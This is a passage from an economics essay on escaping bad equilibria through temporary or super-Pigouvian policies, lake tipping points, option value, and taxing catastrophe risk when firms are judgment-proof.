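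Under the rule, total payoff corresponds to height in Pigou's landscape, and mistakes are less likely to carry people all the way off the highest hill than off any other. In Sandholm's model, the long-run share of time people spend in a state is proportional to e^(U/η), where U is the total payoff in that state and η again measures how error-prone people are.

The difficulty is the long wait, which averaged more than thirty years for two firms. Sandholm acknowledges that it can grow exponentially with the number of people. If each firm's payoff from caution is 4 times the share of its rivals that are cautious, and nothing else changes, the average wait for everyone to become cautious is about 280 years with ten firms and about 30,000 years with twenty. An authority would have to keep to the rule all that time. The wait can be far shorter if people deal mainly with their neighbours, since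 a better choice can then take hold in one place and spread. Sandholm hoped to adapt the pricing rule to such settings but had not yet proved that it works there.

People's foresight, rather than their mistakes, could move an economy between equilibria. Fujishima (2011), in *Evolutionary Implementation of Optimal Number and Size of Cities*, studies people who choose between several cities and the countryside. Economists had argued that only a developer able to move many people at once could found a new city, because it benefits nobody until others arrive. Fujishima's planner instead pays workers for what they currently add to a city's output and charges them for the congestion they currently cause. People can move only at random moments, so they consider how each place will change before they can move again.

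Fujishima proves that if people are patient enough relative to how often they can move, some self-fulfilling path leads from any starting point to the best arrangement. The policy makes private gains match social ones, so if people expect the path that maximises everyone's total payoff over time, they will choose to follow it. The published version, Fujishima (2013), concludes that the worse equilibria are not stable. They still exist, though, because staying put is each person's best choice if everyone expects nobody to move. The policy makes escape possible, but something else must persuade people to expect it.

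### Paying people for those who follow them

Sturm's "super-Pigouvian" policy is meant to remove the need for persuasion. People act one at a time, and the government pays each person for the whole change in social welfare that follows from their choice. This includes the effect on what others choose later, which an ordinary Pigouvian subsidy leaves out. In the two-household example, the first household would gain 1 by entering industry, because the second would follow and total output would be 4 instead of 3.

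Sturm proves that every equilibrium under this policy is efficient, wherever the economy starts. The last person to act has a reason to do what is best for everyone. The person who acts just before can count on that, so they have the same reason, and so on back to the first. At an efficient equilibrium the payments equal ordinary Pigouvian ones, and they differ only in situations that should never last. The proof assumes that people never act simultaneously, which rules out one common cause of coordination failure. The payments can add up to more than total output, so the government must be able to recover the money through lump-sum taxes, which don't depend on what people choose.

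The planner needs to learn only what other people would pay for a change in one person's choice, taking later reactions into account, and need not know which allocation is efficient. But people can answer that only if they can predict prices and transfers after moves that nobody normally makes. Sturm suggests that government researchers could help by estimating how one firm's entry into a new sector affects other firms. Such estimates would be hardest to obtain in the worse equilibrium, where hardly any firms have entered.

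Sturm calibrated a model to South Korea's drive to develop its heavy and chemical industries between 1973 and 1979. Firms in the model can adopt a technology that is about 13 per cent more productive but has more than five times the fixed costs. In the worst equilibrium under Pigouvian policy, firms that start with the old technology are likely to keep it. Compared with that equilibrium, the super-Pigouvian policy is worth a permanent increase of about 2 per cent in the industries' value added. The gain is modest because investment costs use up most of what the new technology produces. Sturm chose two of the parameters, which describe random changes in productivity, to illustrate how several equilibria can arise, so the result is an estimate of what a coordination failure might have cost and does not show that Korea was in danger of one.

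In the calibration, the super-Pigouvian subsidy almost equals the Pigouvian one except when about 12 per cent of firms use the new technology, the point at which the rest begin to follow. Near that point it rises to about five times the fixed costs. A government might be unable to promise that much or to locate such a narrow range. Sturm points out that a subsidy capped at the added fixed cost would change firms' behaviour just as well, and that spreading the payments over a wider range would still rule out the worst equilibrium, though this would cause some misallocation.

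Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, derives subsidies that make a chosen outcome the only equilibrium without making any player prefer it regardless of what the others do. In the assurance game, this suggests a rate below 3, the level needed to make caution the better choice in every case. Heijmans adds that when payoffs are uncertain, overly aggressive intervention may itself cause a coordination failure, so a larger subsidy is not always safer.

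### Redirecting research

A big push can also target inventors. In "The Environment and Directed Technical Change" (2012), Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors model scientists who choose between improving a clean technology and a dirty one. The scientists build on earlier inventions in the field they choose and earn more where sales are larger. If the two technologies are close substitutes, the more advanced one attracts the research and its lead grows.

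Suppose that the dirty technology is twice as productive, so that its product costs half as much, and that buyers respond to prices as in the car example. If their tastes are neutral, they spend eight times as much on the dirty product, and a 1 per cent improvement in the dirty technology is worth eight times as much as one in the clean technology. If research then makes the dirty technology 3 per cent more productive each year while the clean one does not improve, this ratio rises to more than nineteen after ten years. A subsidy for clean research has to outweigh the ratio, so delay makes it more expensive, as it did Arthur's subsidies. Once the clean technology has overtaken the dirty one, clean improvements are worth more and the subsidy can end.

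Acemoglu and co-authors conclude that temporary policies can be enough when clean and dirty technologies are sufficiently close substitutes. They recommend a research subsidy alongside a carbon tax, because a carbon tax alone would have to be excessively high to redirect research. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that car firms facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology, and that a firm's past inventions influenced whether it next pursued clean or dirty technology. This supports path dependence in research, but it does not establish that two stable outcomes exist.

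Inventors in the 2012 model hold a patent for only one period, so they care about today's market, and the direction of research depends on history. Van der Ploeg and Venables describe a later model by Smulders and Zhou (2024) in which innovators look ahead, so that expectations of either a green transition or a stalled one can be self-fulfilling. A research subsidy might accomplish little if inventors expected the next government to cancel it, but a believable commitment to keep it might redirect research before the government had spent much.

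### Promises a government can keep

A government using a temporary policy must promise that the higher rate will last long enough and that it will then end. The first promise is difficult because governments cannot bind their successors. Van der Ploeg and Venables cite work by Besley and Persson in which this inability, together with lobbying, can keep a society in a "climate trap". It may be easier to commit to an institution than to a tax rate, which is an argument for having an independent body manage emission permits, much as a central bank manages money.

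The second promise is difficult because people who receive a subsidy will fight to keep it. Van der Ploeg and Venables advise announcing the end date in advance. They also warn that lobbies may capture a government that chooses which technologies to support, and that big pushes in development policy have not always succeeded.

Dhami and Zeppini (2024), in *Green Technology Adoption under Uncertainty, Increasing Returns, and Complex Adaptive Dynamics*, extend Arthur's model of competing technologies to clean and dirty production. The government announces all its taxes and subsidies before the first firm chooses, and the model assumes that firms believe the announcement. Because the clean technology improves with use, the subsidy can fall over time and end once enough firms have adopted the technology. The model also allows for legal and political limits on taxes and subsidies. Under these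 limits, the government may have to choose between charging the Pigouvian tax and ensuring that the clean technology wins.

### Buyers beyond the border

A government that can tax only some of the people whose choices matter needs a higher rate. Suppose that the car market consists of two countries with equal sales, that buyers copy one another across the border, and that only one country has a tax. The untaxed country's clean share stays at 19 per cent until copying begins. To bring the combined share to 40 per cent, the taxing country must raise its own clean share to 61 per cent, which takes a tax of about 63 per cent instead of 31. Van der Ploeg and Venables cite a finding that, within a country, a carbon tax on a single sector can even increase total emissions if resources move to more polluting sectors.

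A government may be able to use trade policy to encourage carbon pricing abroad. William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members price carbon and charge tariffs on imports from countries that do not. The European Union's proposed border tax would give exporting countries a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the revenue. Van der Ploeg and Venables think that either policy could lead one country after another to price carbon, and they cite work by Heal and Kunreuther in which a fairly small group of countries can tip all the rest. Such a group needs a market that outsiders are unwilling to lose.

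Tariffs do not help a country that cannot afford the clean technology. Dhami and Zeppini find that poorer countries may be unable to afford the subsidies needed to secure its adoption, and argue for an international fund to pay for them. Richer countries would need persuading to contribute, because each would benefit from the others' payments even if it paid nothing.

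## Tipping points, irreversibility and the value of waiting

A government that ends a tax on petrol cars too soon loses time and money but can try again, which isn't possible after some other changes. People use "irreversible" for many kinds of change, and a tax can undo only some of them. This section distinguishes four obstacles to reversing a change.

| Obstacle | What going back would take | Example |
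|---|---|---|
| Costly reversal | Money or effort, possibly more than the old state is worth | A typist retrains on a different keyboard |
| Hysteresis | A larger change than the one that caused the shift | Buyers who have taken to electric cars return to petrol only if the government subsidises it |
| Strict irreversibility | Nothing would be enough | A species dies out |
| Lock-in by other people's choices | Many people moving together | A railway wants a new gauge but needs its neighbours to convert too |

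If a change is possible but costly to reverse, a regulator can add the expected cost of reversal to the tax. Hysteresis may call for a large temporary tax. Lock-in caused by other people's choices may call for a joint decision, like Sweden's switch to driving on the right. If a change is strictly irreversible, a tax can work only before it happens.

### A lake with a tipping point

Farmers around a shallow lake use fertiliser, and rain washes some of its phosphorus into the water. Algae feed on the phosphorus and cloud the lake. Plants on the lake bed then die for lack of light, and the water fleas that eat algae disappear with them. The lake may then stay murky even after farmers cut their fertiliser use to a level that used to be harmless.

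Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe this with a single equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the algae and dx/dt is its rate of change. The loading, a, is the inflow from farms, and b is the rate at which phosphorus settles or flows away. The last term is phosphorus that the lake releases back into the water. This release is tiny when x is small, grows fastest when x is about 0.6, and approaches 1 as x becomes large.

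The lake is at rest when a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). If b is above about 0.65, each loading leads to a single level of phosphorus, which rises and falls with farmers' fertiliser use. If b is lower, the lake has a tipping point, a phosphorus level beyond which it moves by itself to a different state.

| b | Lake turns murky when loading passes | Lake clears when loading falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.1021 | 0.0898 |
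| 0.52 | 0.0735 | 0.0196 |
| 0.48 | 0.0617 | Never |

In the lake with b = 0.52, a small increase in loading past 0.0735 raises phosphorus from 0.31 to 1.44. A loading of 0.05, which would have kept phosphorus at 0.13 before the shift, now leaves it at 1.31. To clear the lake, farmers must bring the loading below 0.0196, nearly three-quarters less than the level at which it tipped. Once it has cleared, they can return to 0.05 and the lake will stay clear.

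When b is 0.48, even a complete ban on fertiliser can come too late to clear a murky lake. With no loading, the lake is at rest when 0.48x = x²/(1 + x²), which is true at x = 0, 0.75 and 1.33. A lake that starts above 0.75 moves to 1.33 and stays there. In general, a murky lake can remain murky without any loading if b is ½ or less.

Whether the damage is irreversible depends on what people can change. Mäler and colleagues point out that releasing certain fish can alter b and so restore the lake. A tax on fertiliser affects only a, so it cannot restore the lake, though a biologist may be able to do so with a costly intervention. The regulator may also not know which kind of lake it has. Estimates of these parameters vary considerably between lakes, and a difference of 0.04 in b is enough to determine whether farmers can restore a lake.

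Careful measurement could reveal that the tipping point is near. In the lake with b = 0.52, a small rise in loading eventually raises phosphorus by 3.6 times that rise when loading is 0.05, and by about 28 times when it is 0.073, close to the tipping point. But the lake also takes about eight times as long to settle at the higher loading. A regulator who measures the damage soon after each change will therefore underestimate it most near the tipping point.

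### Taxing the communities around the lake

Mäler and colleagues suppose several communities share a lake with b = 0.6, so a shift is reversible. Each community's welfare is ln(aᵢ) − x², where aᵢ is its own loading and ln(aᵢ) is its gain from farming. If they cooperate, their best total loading is 0.1, only 2 per cent below the tipping point. The table compares this with what two communities do if each maximises its own welfare, assuming loadings stay constant.

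| Outcome | Total loading | Phosphorus | Welfare of each community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.1000 | 0.33 | −3.10 |
| Clear equilibrium | 0.1012 | 0.36 | −3.11 |
| Murky equilibrium | 0.2108 | 1.51 | −4.53 |

The communities lose almost nothing by failing to cooperate when the lake is clear, but a great deal when it is murky. If they gave clean water about a third of the weight it has here, however, they would do best to let the lake turn murky and farm more intensively.

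A tax can correct each community's incentive to pollute. When loadings can vary over time and the communities discount the future at 3 per cent, the best long-run loading, a*, is about 0.101. With n communities, the tax per unit of loading that supports it is (n − 1)/a*, or about 9.9 for two communities. At that level, one more unit of loading is worth n/a* to the community that adds it and costs all the communities together the same amount. The community bears 1/n of that cost itself, and the tax charges it for the rest.

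With two communities, this constant tax leads to the best outcome even if the lake starts in the murky equilibrium. With a hundred, the lake has two stable outcomes under the tax. Phosphorus settles at the best level of 0.35 or, if the lake starts out murky enough, at 1.00.

The tax fails because it replaces the communities' own concern for the lake. Two communities each bear half the damage and cut their loading sharply if the lake is murky, but a hundred communities each bear only a hundredth of the damage and respond almost entirely to the tax. Since the tax is constant, their total loading stays close to 0.101 whatever the condition of the lake. That is the right loading for a clear lake, but a murky lake recovers only if loading falls below 0.0898.

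With very many communities, total loading is roughly inversely proportional to the tax, so raising the tax by about an eighth would be enough to clear the lake. The authority could then lower the tax, as with a temporary tax on petrol cars. If the lake had just tipped, the tax would have to rise almost fourfold if b were 0.52, while no tax would clear the lake if b were 0.48.

An authority could achieve the best path exactly by changing the tax continuously, but Mäler and colleagues thought this very difficult in practice. A simpler method is to tie the tax rate to the lake's condition. Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues (2010), in *On the Optimal Taxation of Common-Pool Resources*, calculated three such taxes for two communities that adjust their loadings in response to what they observe in the lake. Phosphorus starts at 0.6, and without a tax it would settle at 0.383.

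| Tax per unit of loading | Long-run phosphorus | Share of the welfare loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9, whatever the condition of the lake | 0.353 | 47% |
| 4.4x | 0.353 | 48% |
| 0.9x + 6x² | 0.353 | 55% |

All three taxes bring the lake to the best long-run state, but very slowly. It takes more than 2,000 units of the model's time under the taxes, but the lake is almost there after 25 under the best management. Even the most responsive tax therefore recovers only about half of the loss. Kossioris and colleagues also assume that the communities will coordinate on the best equilibrium if several are possible, but it is often doubtful that they will.

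Later work suggests that communities may sometimes do fairly well without a tax. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2025) uses a version of the model based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. If two users fix their phosphorus loadings in advance, the lake can end up clear or murky, depending on its initial condition. If they adjust their loadings as the lake's condition changes, it always ends up clear, with phosphorus at 0.88 on the model's scale, compared with 0.85 under full cooperation. Mäler and colleagues had expected such adjustments to make pollution worse, because each user can pollute more knowing that the others will cut back.

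The result depends on how much phosphorus has built up in the mud. When Cai and colleagues raise that amount by about a third, the lake can settle at 0.62 or at 4.68. Full cooperation does not help much, since it also has two outcomes, at 0.60 and 4.65. In that case, even users who cooperated fully would choose to leave a badly polluted lake polluted. The method may also miss some equilibria, so it does not prove that users left to themselves would reach the good one.

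### Two plans that satisfy the same condition

In Mallory's river example, a regulator could find the higher of two peaks by comparing the firms' profits at each, but when pollution accumulates, the regulator has to compare entire future paths. *Optimality of irreversible pollution accumulation* (Tahvonen and Withagen, 1996) models pollution that decays naturally until its stock passes a critical level, after which decay stops and everything people add is permanent.

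Under the right tax, the benefit of one more unit of emissions always equals the present value of all the harm it will do, including any damage to the environment's ability to absorb pollution. Two very different plans can satisfy this condition. A reversible plan keeps pollution below the critical level and lets emissions continue forever at the rate nature can absorb. An irreversible plan lets pollution pass the critical level and then reduces emissions towards zero, because the pollution no longer decays.

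In a numerical example, pollution starts at 166.5 and the critical level is 200. The reversible plan lowers pollution towards 100, where emissions can continue at 10 units a period. Under the irreversible plan, pollution crosses the critical level after about ten periods and eventually approaches 367. Tahvonen and Withagen chose the numbers so that the two plans are worth the same. With slightly different numbers, one plan would be better, but a regulator could not tell which by checking that the tax equals marginal harm, because it does under both plans.

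The tax can even fall as the environment nears the point of no return. Part of the tax reflects the loss of natural decay of pollution, and little of that decay remains near the critical level. Under the irreversible plan, emissions would then rise and the correct tax would fall just before natural decay stopped.

The only general way to choose is to add up the benefits and harms of each plan. Suppose a reversible plan is worth 10 a year for ever, and an irreversible one is worth 30 a year for ten years and 2 a year after that. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the reversible plan is worth 500 and the irreversible one about 350. At 5 per cent, they are worth 200 and about 256. The irreversible plan is worth more at any rate above about 3.4 per cent, so a modest disagreement about the discount rate can determine whether to destroy something permanently.

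Tahvonen and Withagen prove that the reversible plan is best if, at the critical level, the lasting harm from one more unit is at least as great as the benefit of the first unit of emissions. In their example, the first unit is worth 22. At their discount rate of 20 per cent a period, the lasting harm is 12, so the test is inconclusive. At 10 per cent, the harm is 24, so the reversible plan is best. A high starting level of pollution can favour the irreversible plan, because a clean-up would require a long period of low emissions.

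Fisheries and other renewable resources raise a similar problem when reproduction drops sharply once the stock falls below some level. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2025) finds that, with hysteresis and a large drop, a resource that falls into the low state should be left there because rebuilding it would cost too much. Protecting it beforehand could still have been well worthwhile, which the remediability test would miss.

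### What an irreversible choice destroys

In these models the planner knows how much harm pollution will do. If people expect to learn more, an irreversible act has a further disadvantage, because it leaves them unable to use what they learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this disadvantage in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called its option value.

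Suppose a developer could build on a wetland that nobody could restore afterwards. Building now yields 60, and building next year yields 50. The damage to other people will be either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and a study will show which by next year.

If the developer builds now, the expected gain to society is 60 − 50 = 10. If everyone waits, there is an even chance that the study finds no harm and building then yields 50. Otherwise the wetland stays as it is and the gain is zero. Waiting is therefore worth 25 on average, so society would do better to wait even though building now passes an ordinary test of expected costs and benefits.

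The advantage comes entirely from the study. Without it, building next year would bring 50 and do expected damage of 50, so waiting would be worth nothing and building at once would be better. Option value is a reason to delay only if people are likely to learn something in the meantime that would change their decision.

Suppose the authority charges a tax of 50, the expected damage, on building this year, and a tax equal to the actual damage, 0 or 100, on building next year. Whether the developer waits depends on who else could use the site.

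| Situation | Developer's gain from building now | Developer's gain from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site is secure, tax of 50 | 10 | 25 | Waits |
| Rival would take the site, tax of 50 | 10 | 0 | Builds |
| Rival would take the site, tax of 75 | −15 | 0 | Waits |

A developer with a secure site takes the option's value into account because they keep the option, but one who expects to lose the site has no reason to care about an option that would go to someone else. The tax covers the expected damage to the wetland but not the loss of the chance to decide later. Adding the value of that chance, 25, raises the tax to 75 and restores the right choice. If the rival faces the same tax, they wait too.

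Adding 25 to the tax of 50 is right only when the developer would otherwise ignore the option to wait. Suppose building now yielded 80. Society would gain 30 from building now and 25 from waiting, so building now would be better. A developer with a secure site would build now if the tax were 50. If the tax were 75, the same developer would gain only 5 by building now and would wait, which would be worse for society. An authority could therefore leave the tax at 50 and give one developer an exclusive right to the site.

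The tax must also depend on what the study finds. If the authority charged 50 next year whatever the result, even a secure developer would gain nothing by waiting, because the yield would also be 50, and so would build now for a gain of 10. A tax fixed at expected damage removes the private reward for learning, even though it is correct on average in both years.

A rival can do harm even if it is not certain to take the site. Waiting is then worth 25 times the probability that the site stays free, and the developer builds instead of waiting once the risk of losing the site exceeds 60 per cent.

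Suppose instead that two developers are competing for the site, and each has an even chance of getting it if both wait. Waiting is then worth 12.5 to each, more than the 10 from building now, but only if the other waits. This is an assurance game, like the one between the two cautious firms. With three developers and equal chances, waiting is worth only 8.3 to each even if both others wait, so each would rather build now. Models in which AI companies fear that a rival will get ahead have a similar structure.

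### When prevention is also irreversible

Option value does not always favour protecting the environment. A power company that replaces its coal plants cannot recover the money if the damage from coal turns out to be small. Charles Kolstad (1996) and Robert Pindyck (2000) stressed that such sunk costs are a reason to delay prevention, while lasting environmental damage is a reason to act sooner. Theory alone does not show which reason is stronger.

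Suppose a town could build a water treatment plant for 40, with no resale value. The town's untreated waste is equally likely to be harmless or to eventually do damage of 100, and the town will know which next year. Building now costs 40 for certain. If the town waits, it has an even chance of needing the plant, in which case it pays 40 for the plant and suffers damage of 10 in the meantime. The average cost of waiting is half of 50, or 25, so the town should wait.

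If a year of harmful waste would tip the lake for good, the same study would finish too late for the town to act on its result. Waiting would then have an even chance of causing the full damage of 100, or 50 on average, so the town should build the plant at once.

Kolstad also showed that the build-up of pollution is not in itself a reason for extra caution. If people can make up for excessive emissions today by emitting less later, they lose little by waiting for information. The build-up justifies extra caution only if they might later want to emit less than zero. That could happen in the lake with b = 0.48, where even zero loading would not restore the lake after it had tipped.

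### A tax on the risk of tipping

None of this means that a tax has to ignore tipping points. A regulator can include the risk in the tax before anything has happened:

tax = ordinary marginal damage + (increase in the probability of tipping from one more unit) × (loss if the system tips).

A tax on the risk of tipping works best when nobody knows exactly where the tipping point is. If the regulator knew that a lake would tip at a loading of 0.0735, the risk would jump from zero to certainty at that level, and a limit on loading would be simpler than a tax. When the tipping point is uncertain, the risk rises gradually with loading. Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.10, and tipping would cost 400. Within that range, each extra 0.001 of loading raises the chance of tipping by 2.5 percentage points and the expected loss by 10, so the tax can be 10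 for each 0.001.

The regulator also learns from experience. If the loading reaches 0.08 and the lake stays clear, the tipping point must lie between 0.08 and 0.10. Each further 0.001 then adds 5 percentage points to the risk of tipping, so this part of the tax should double to 20. The lake staying clear shows that past loadings were safe, but it also makes the next increase more dangerous. Above 0.10 the lake is certain to have tipped, and this part of the tax falls to zero. The regulator still has to compare total values on both sides of the tipping point to be sure that the economy is on the right one.

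Economists usually recommend a carbon tax equal to the present value of the harm from one more tonne of emissions, which they call the social cost of carbon. *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes* contrasts this with climatologists' concern about large shifts, such as a reversal of the Gulf Stream. In de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg's *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, the best carbon tax has an ordinary Pigouvian part and further parts for the risk of catastrophe. Society should also save more to be better prepared if a catastrophe happens, though a carbon tax reduces the need for this by making a catastrophe less likely.

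In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) model a policymaker who does not know the threshold at which the climate will tip but learns about it from each period that passes without tipping. The possibility of an abrupt, irreversible shift raises the optimal carbon tax, by an amount that grows over time, and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Lemoine and Traeger (2016) found that the possibility of several tipping points triggering one another nearly doubles today's optimal carbon tax, lowers peak warming by about 1°C, and raises the cost of delaying optimal policy until mid-century by nearly 150 per cent.

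A later synthesis by Dietz, Rising and colleagues, *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), found a smaller effect. It combined earlier studies of eight tipping points in one model. Together, the tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon by 24.5 per cent, from $52.03 to $64.80 a tonne.

| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Release of methane from the ocean floor | +13.1% |
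| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | +0.1% |
| Slowdown of Atlantic currents | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective sea ice and snow | −1.7% |

Some of these figures are small because the underlying studies left out losses. The Amazon estimate includes only the carbon that dying forest would release, equal to about five years of current emissions. Slower Atlantic currents reduce the total because they would spare some countries harmful warming.

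The results also vary widely around the average. When Dietz and colleagues varied all their assumptions, the social cost of carbon rose by 42.8 per cent on average, but it at least doubled in roughly a tenth of the runs. With a stronger aversion to risk, the average increase was 58.2 per cent but the median only 22 per cent, so a few very bad runs account for much of the increase in the tax. Steve Keen and others argued that the estimates were too low to make sense. In a 2022 reply, Dietz and colleagues agreed that they were probably underestimates, since the model omits some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of damage.

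A tax of this kind has to be in force before the tipping event. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) compares several models with DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy. In these models, the social cost of carbon is significantly higher than in DICE until a tipping event happens, because cutting emissions may still prevent or delay it. That reason no longer applies after the event, but the social cost of carbon may jump again if one event makes others more likely.

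A government that does not trust these estimates can choose a limit and set the price needed to stay within it, much as Baumol and Oates proposed for rivers. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which uses the 2023 version of DICE, puts the price at $50 a tonne on the path that best balances costs and benefits and $76 if warming must stay below 2°C. The limit has the same effect as assuming that damage rises very steeply at 2°C.

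The price then depends on where the government sets the limit, just as the tax on risk depends on the government's estimates of the probability and the loss. Neither estimate has to be exact for the tax to improve on ignoring the risk, but the loss must be finite, which is hard to assume if a catastrophe could end a society.

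## Catastrophes that happen only once

A regulator can tax the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by the same rule as for the lake, setting the tax equal to the added probability of disaster times the loss. If a project adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, the tax is $10 billion. A firm that expects to gain $12 billion from the project goes ahead, a firm that expects to gain $8 billion does not, and both decisions are right.

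The tax is meant to make the firm take the risk into account beforehand. It does not compensate anyone, because if the catastrophe never happens, the firm has paid $10 billion for harm that nobody suffered, and if it does happen, the payment covers only a ten-thousandth of the loss.

When many firms risk causing the same catastrophe and it can happen only once, each project adds less risk as more of the others go ahead, because a second cause would do no further damage. Suppose 100 firms could each run a project with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing the $100 trillion loss, and each project is worth $450 billion to its firm. If no other firm goes ahead, a project adds the full 1 per cent, so the tax is $1 trillion. That is more than the project is worth, and no firm starts. If the other 99 projects are already running, the chance of catastrophe is 63 per cent, and one more project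 raises it by only 0.37 percentage points. Every firm then carries on, because the tax has fallen to $370 billion, which is less than the project is worth.

Both outcomes are equilibria under a correctly calculated tax. The 100 projects together yield $45 trillion and cause an expected loss of $63 trillion, so having none would be better. As with the slaughterhouse and the brewery, marginal damage is lowest where total damage is greatest. A fixed tax of $1 trillion per project would stop them all, but the regulator would have to charge it even when the formula gave a lower figure.

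### Why a clean record proves little

The regulator in the factory town corrected its mistakes by observing the damage, but a once-only catastrophe gives a regulator no damage to observe until it is too late. If each trial of some activity carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of getting through 100 trials without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A regulator that based its tax on observed harm would then still be charging nothing.

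A regulator can still learn something from a clean record. Suppose the regulator thinks the risk per trial is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. After 100 trials without a disaster, the probability that the risk is 1 per cent falls from 50 to 27 per cent. The expected risk of the next trial falls from 0.505 to 0.277 per cent, so for a loss of $100 trillion the tax should fall from $505 billion to $277 billion. Bringing the probability of the higher risk below 1 per cent would take about 460 clean trials. But if the risk were in fact 1 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe within those trials would be 99 per cent.

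Regulators must therefore rely on indirect evidence. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point to near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical extrapolation from smaller disasters, and trends in technology. Estimates based on such evidence are imprecise. One they cite puts the yearly risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, from a crisis like the Cuban one, at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. A tax based on that estimate could be 25 times higher at the top of the range than at the bottom.

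### Firms that cannot pay

Under liability, the regulator would not need to estimate the risk, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns. In law, someone who cannot pay a judgment in full is "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained that a person with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability.

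The gap between expected harm and expected liability is far larger for a catastrophe. If a firm worth $500 billion adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $100 trillion loss, the expected harm is $10 billion. The firm can lose at most $500 billion under liability, so its expected payment is $50 million, or 0.5 per cent of the expected harm.

The firm may therefore take on projects that are not worth their risk, as when an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may also take too little care. In Shavell's model, an injurer who doesn't mind risk chooses spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)y, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and y is the injurer's assets. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the whole harm.

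Suppose the risk is 5,000 divided by the number of dollars the firm spends on safety, so that doubling the spending halves the risk.

| | Spending on safety | Risk of catastrophe | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's choice under liability | $50 million | 1 in 10,000 | $10.05 billion |
| Best choice | $707 million | 1 in 141,000 | $1.41 billion |

A negligence rule, which frees a firm from liability if it has taken proper care, gives a stronger incentive. Shavell shows that it can produce the right level of care even when the injurer's assets are somewhat smaller than the harm. Here, though, proper care costs $707 million, while taking less care costs the firm only $100 million, with $50 million in safety spending and $50 million in expected liability. The firm would need $25 trillion in assets to prefer proper care.

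A tax does better, since the firm can afford $10 billion. If the tax depends on the actual risk, the firm will choose to spend $707 million on safety, but the authority must be able to observe how careful the firm is. If the project adds a risk of more than 1 in 200, the firm can't pay the tax, because it would owe more than it is worth.

Compulsory insurance also replaces a possible ruinous payment with a smaller, certain one. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires cover of $500,000, the premium is $5,000. Few such people would buy this cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

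Insurance improves care only if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy and therefore spends less on inspections and staff training. Without the policy, it would at least have had its own $200 million at stake. The Soviet Union had a ban on liability insurance when Shavell wrote in 1986, apparently because it feared that insurance would weaken deterrence.

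Insurance can only do so much, because insurers have limited assets too. If they could together pay out $1 trillion, the firm in the example would pay a premium of $100 million on top of its own expected liability of $50 million, raising its share of the expected harm from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. An insurer that promised to cover the full $100 trillion would itself be judgment-proof, and would have no reason to charge for losses it could never pay. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no insurers to pay claims, no courts to enforce them and no one to make them.

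The state could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can operate. Shavell shows that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm, because a stricter one shuts out people whose activity is worth its risk. A chemical plant, for example, could cause millions of dollars in losses but might have an expected loss of only $100,000, which a small company could easily afford. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, requiring assets equal to the harm would amount to a ban.

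Safety rules and the threat of prison do not depend on what a firm owns. But a firm that obeys a safety rule pays almost nothing for the risk that remains. If a rule made the firm in the table spend $707 million on safety, the remaining expected harm would also be $707 million, but liability for that harm would cost the firm only $3.5 million. The firm would still take on too many projects unless the state also taxed the remaining risk.

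### When nobody can put a figure on the loss

These calculations used a loss of $100 trillion. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes has no stable value, a result known as the dismal theorem.

It starts from the premise that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. If η, a measure of risk aversion, is 2, as is commonly assumed, a unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved and 100 times as much to people left with a tenth. To decide how much to give up today for a guaranteed extra unit in the future, one averages these values over all possible outcomes.

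Suppose the growth of consumption, measured in logarithms, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. Leaving aside discounting, the average value of a future unit is then

exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

If μ is zero and η is 2, this is about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3. It is finite for any known s, but people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, in which rare disasters hardly ever appear. No finite number of observations can rule out a large s. As s increases, its probability shrinks more slowly than the value of a future unit grows, so the average over all possible values of s is infinite.

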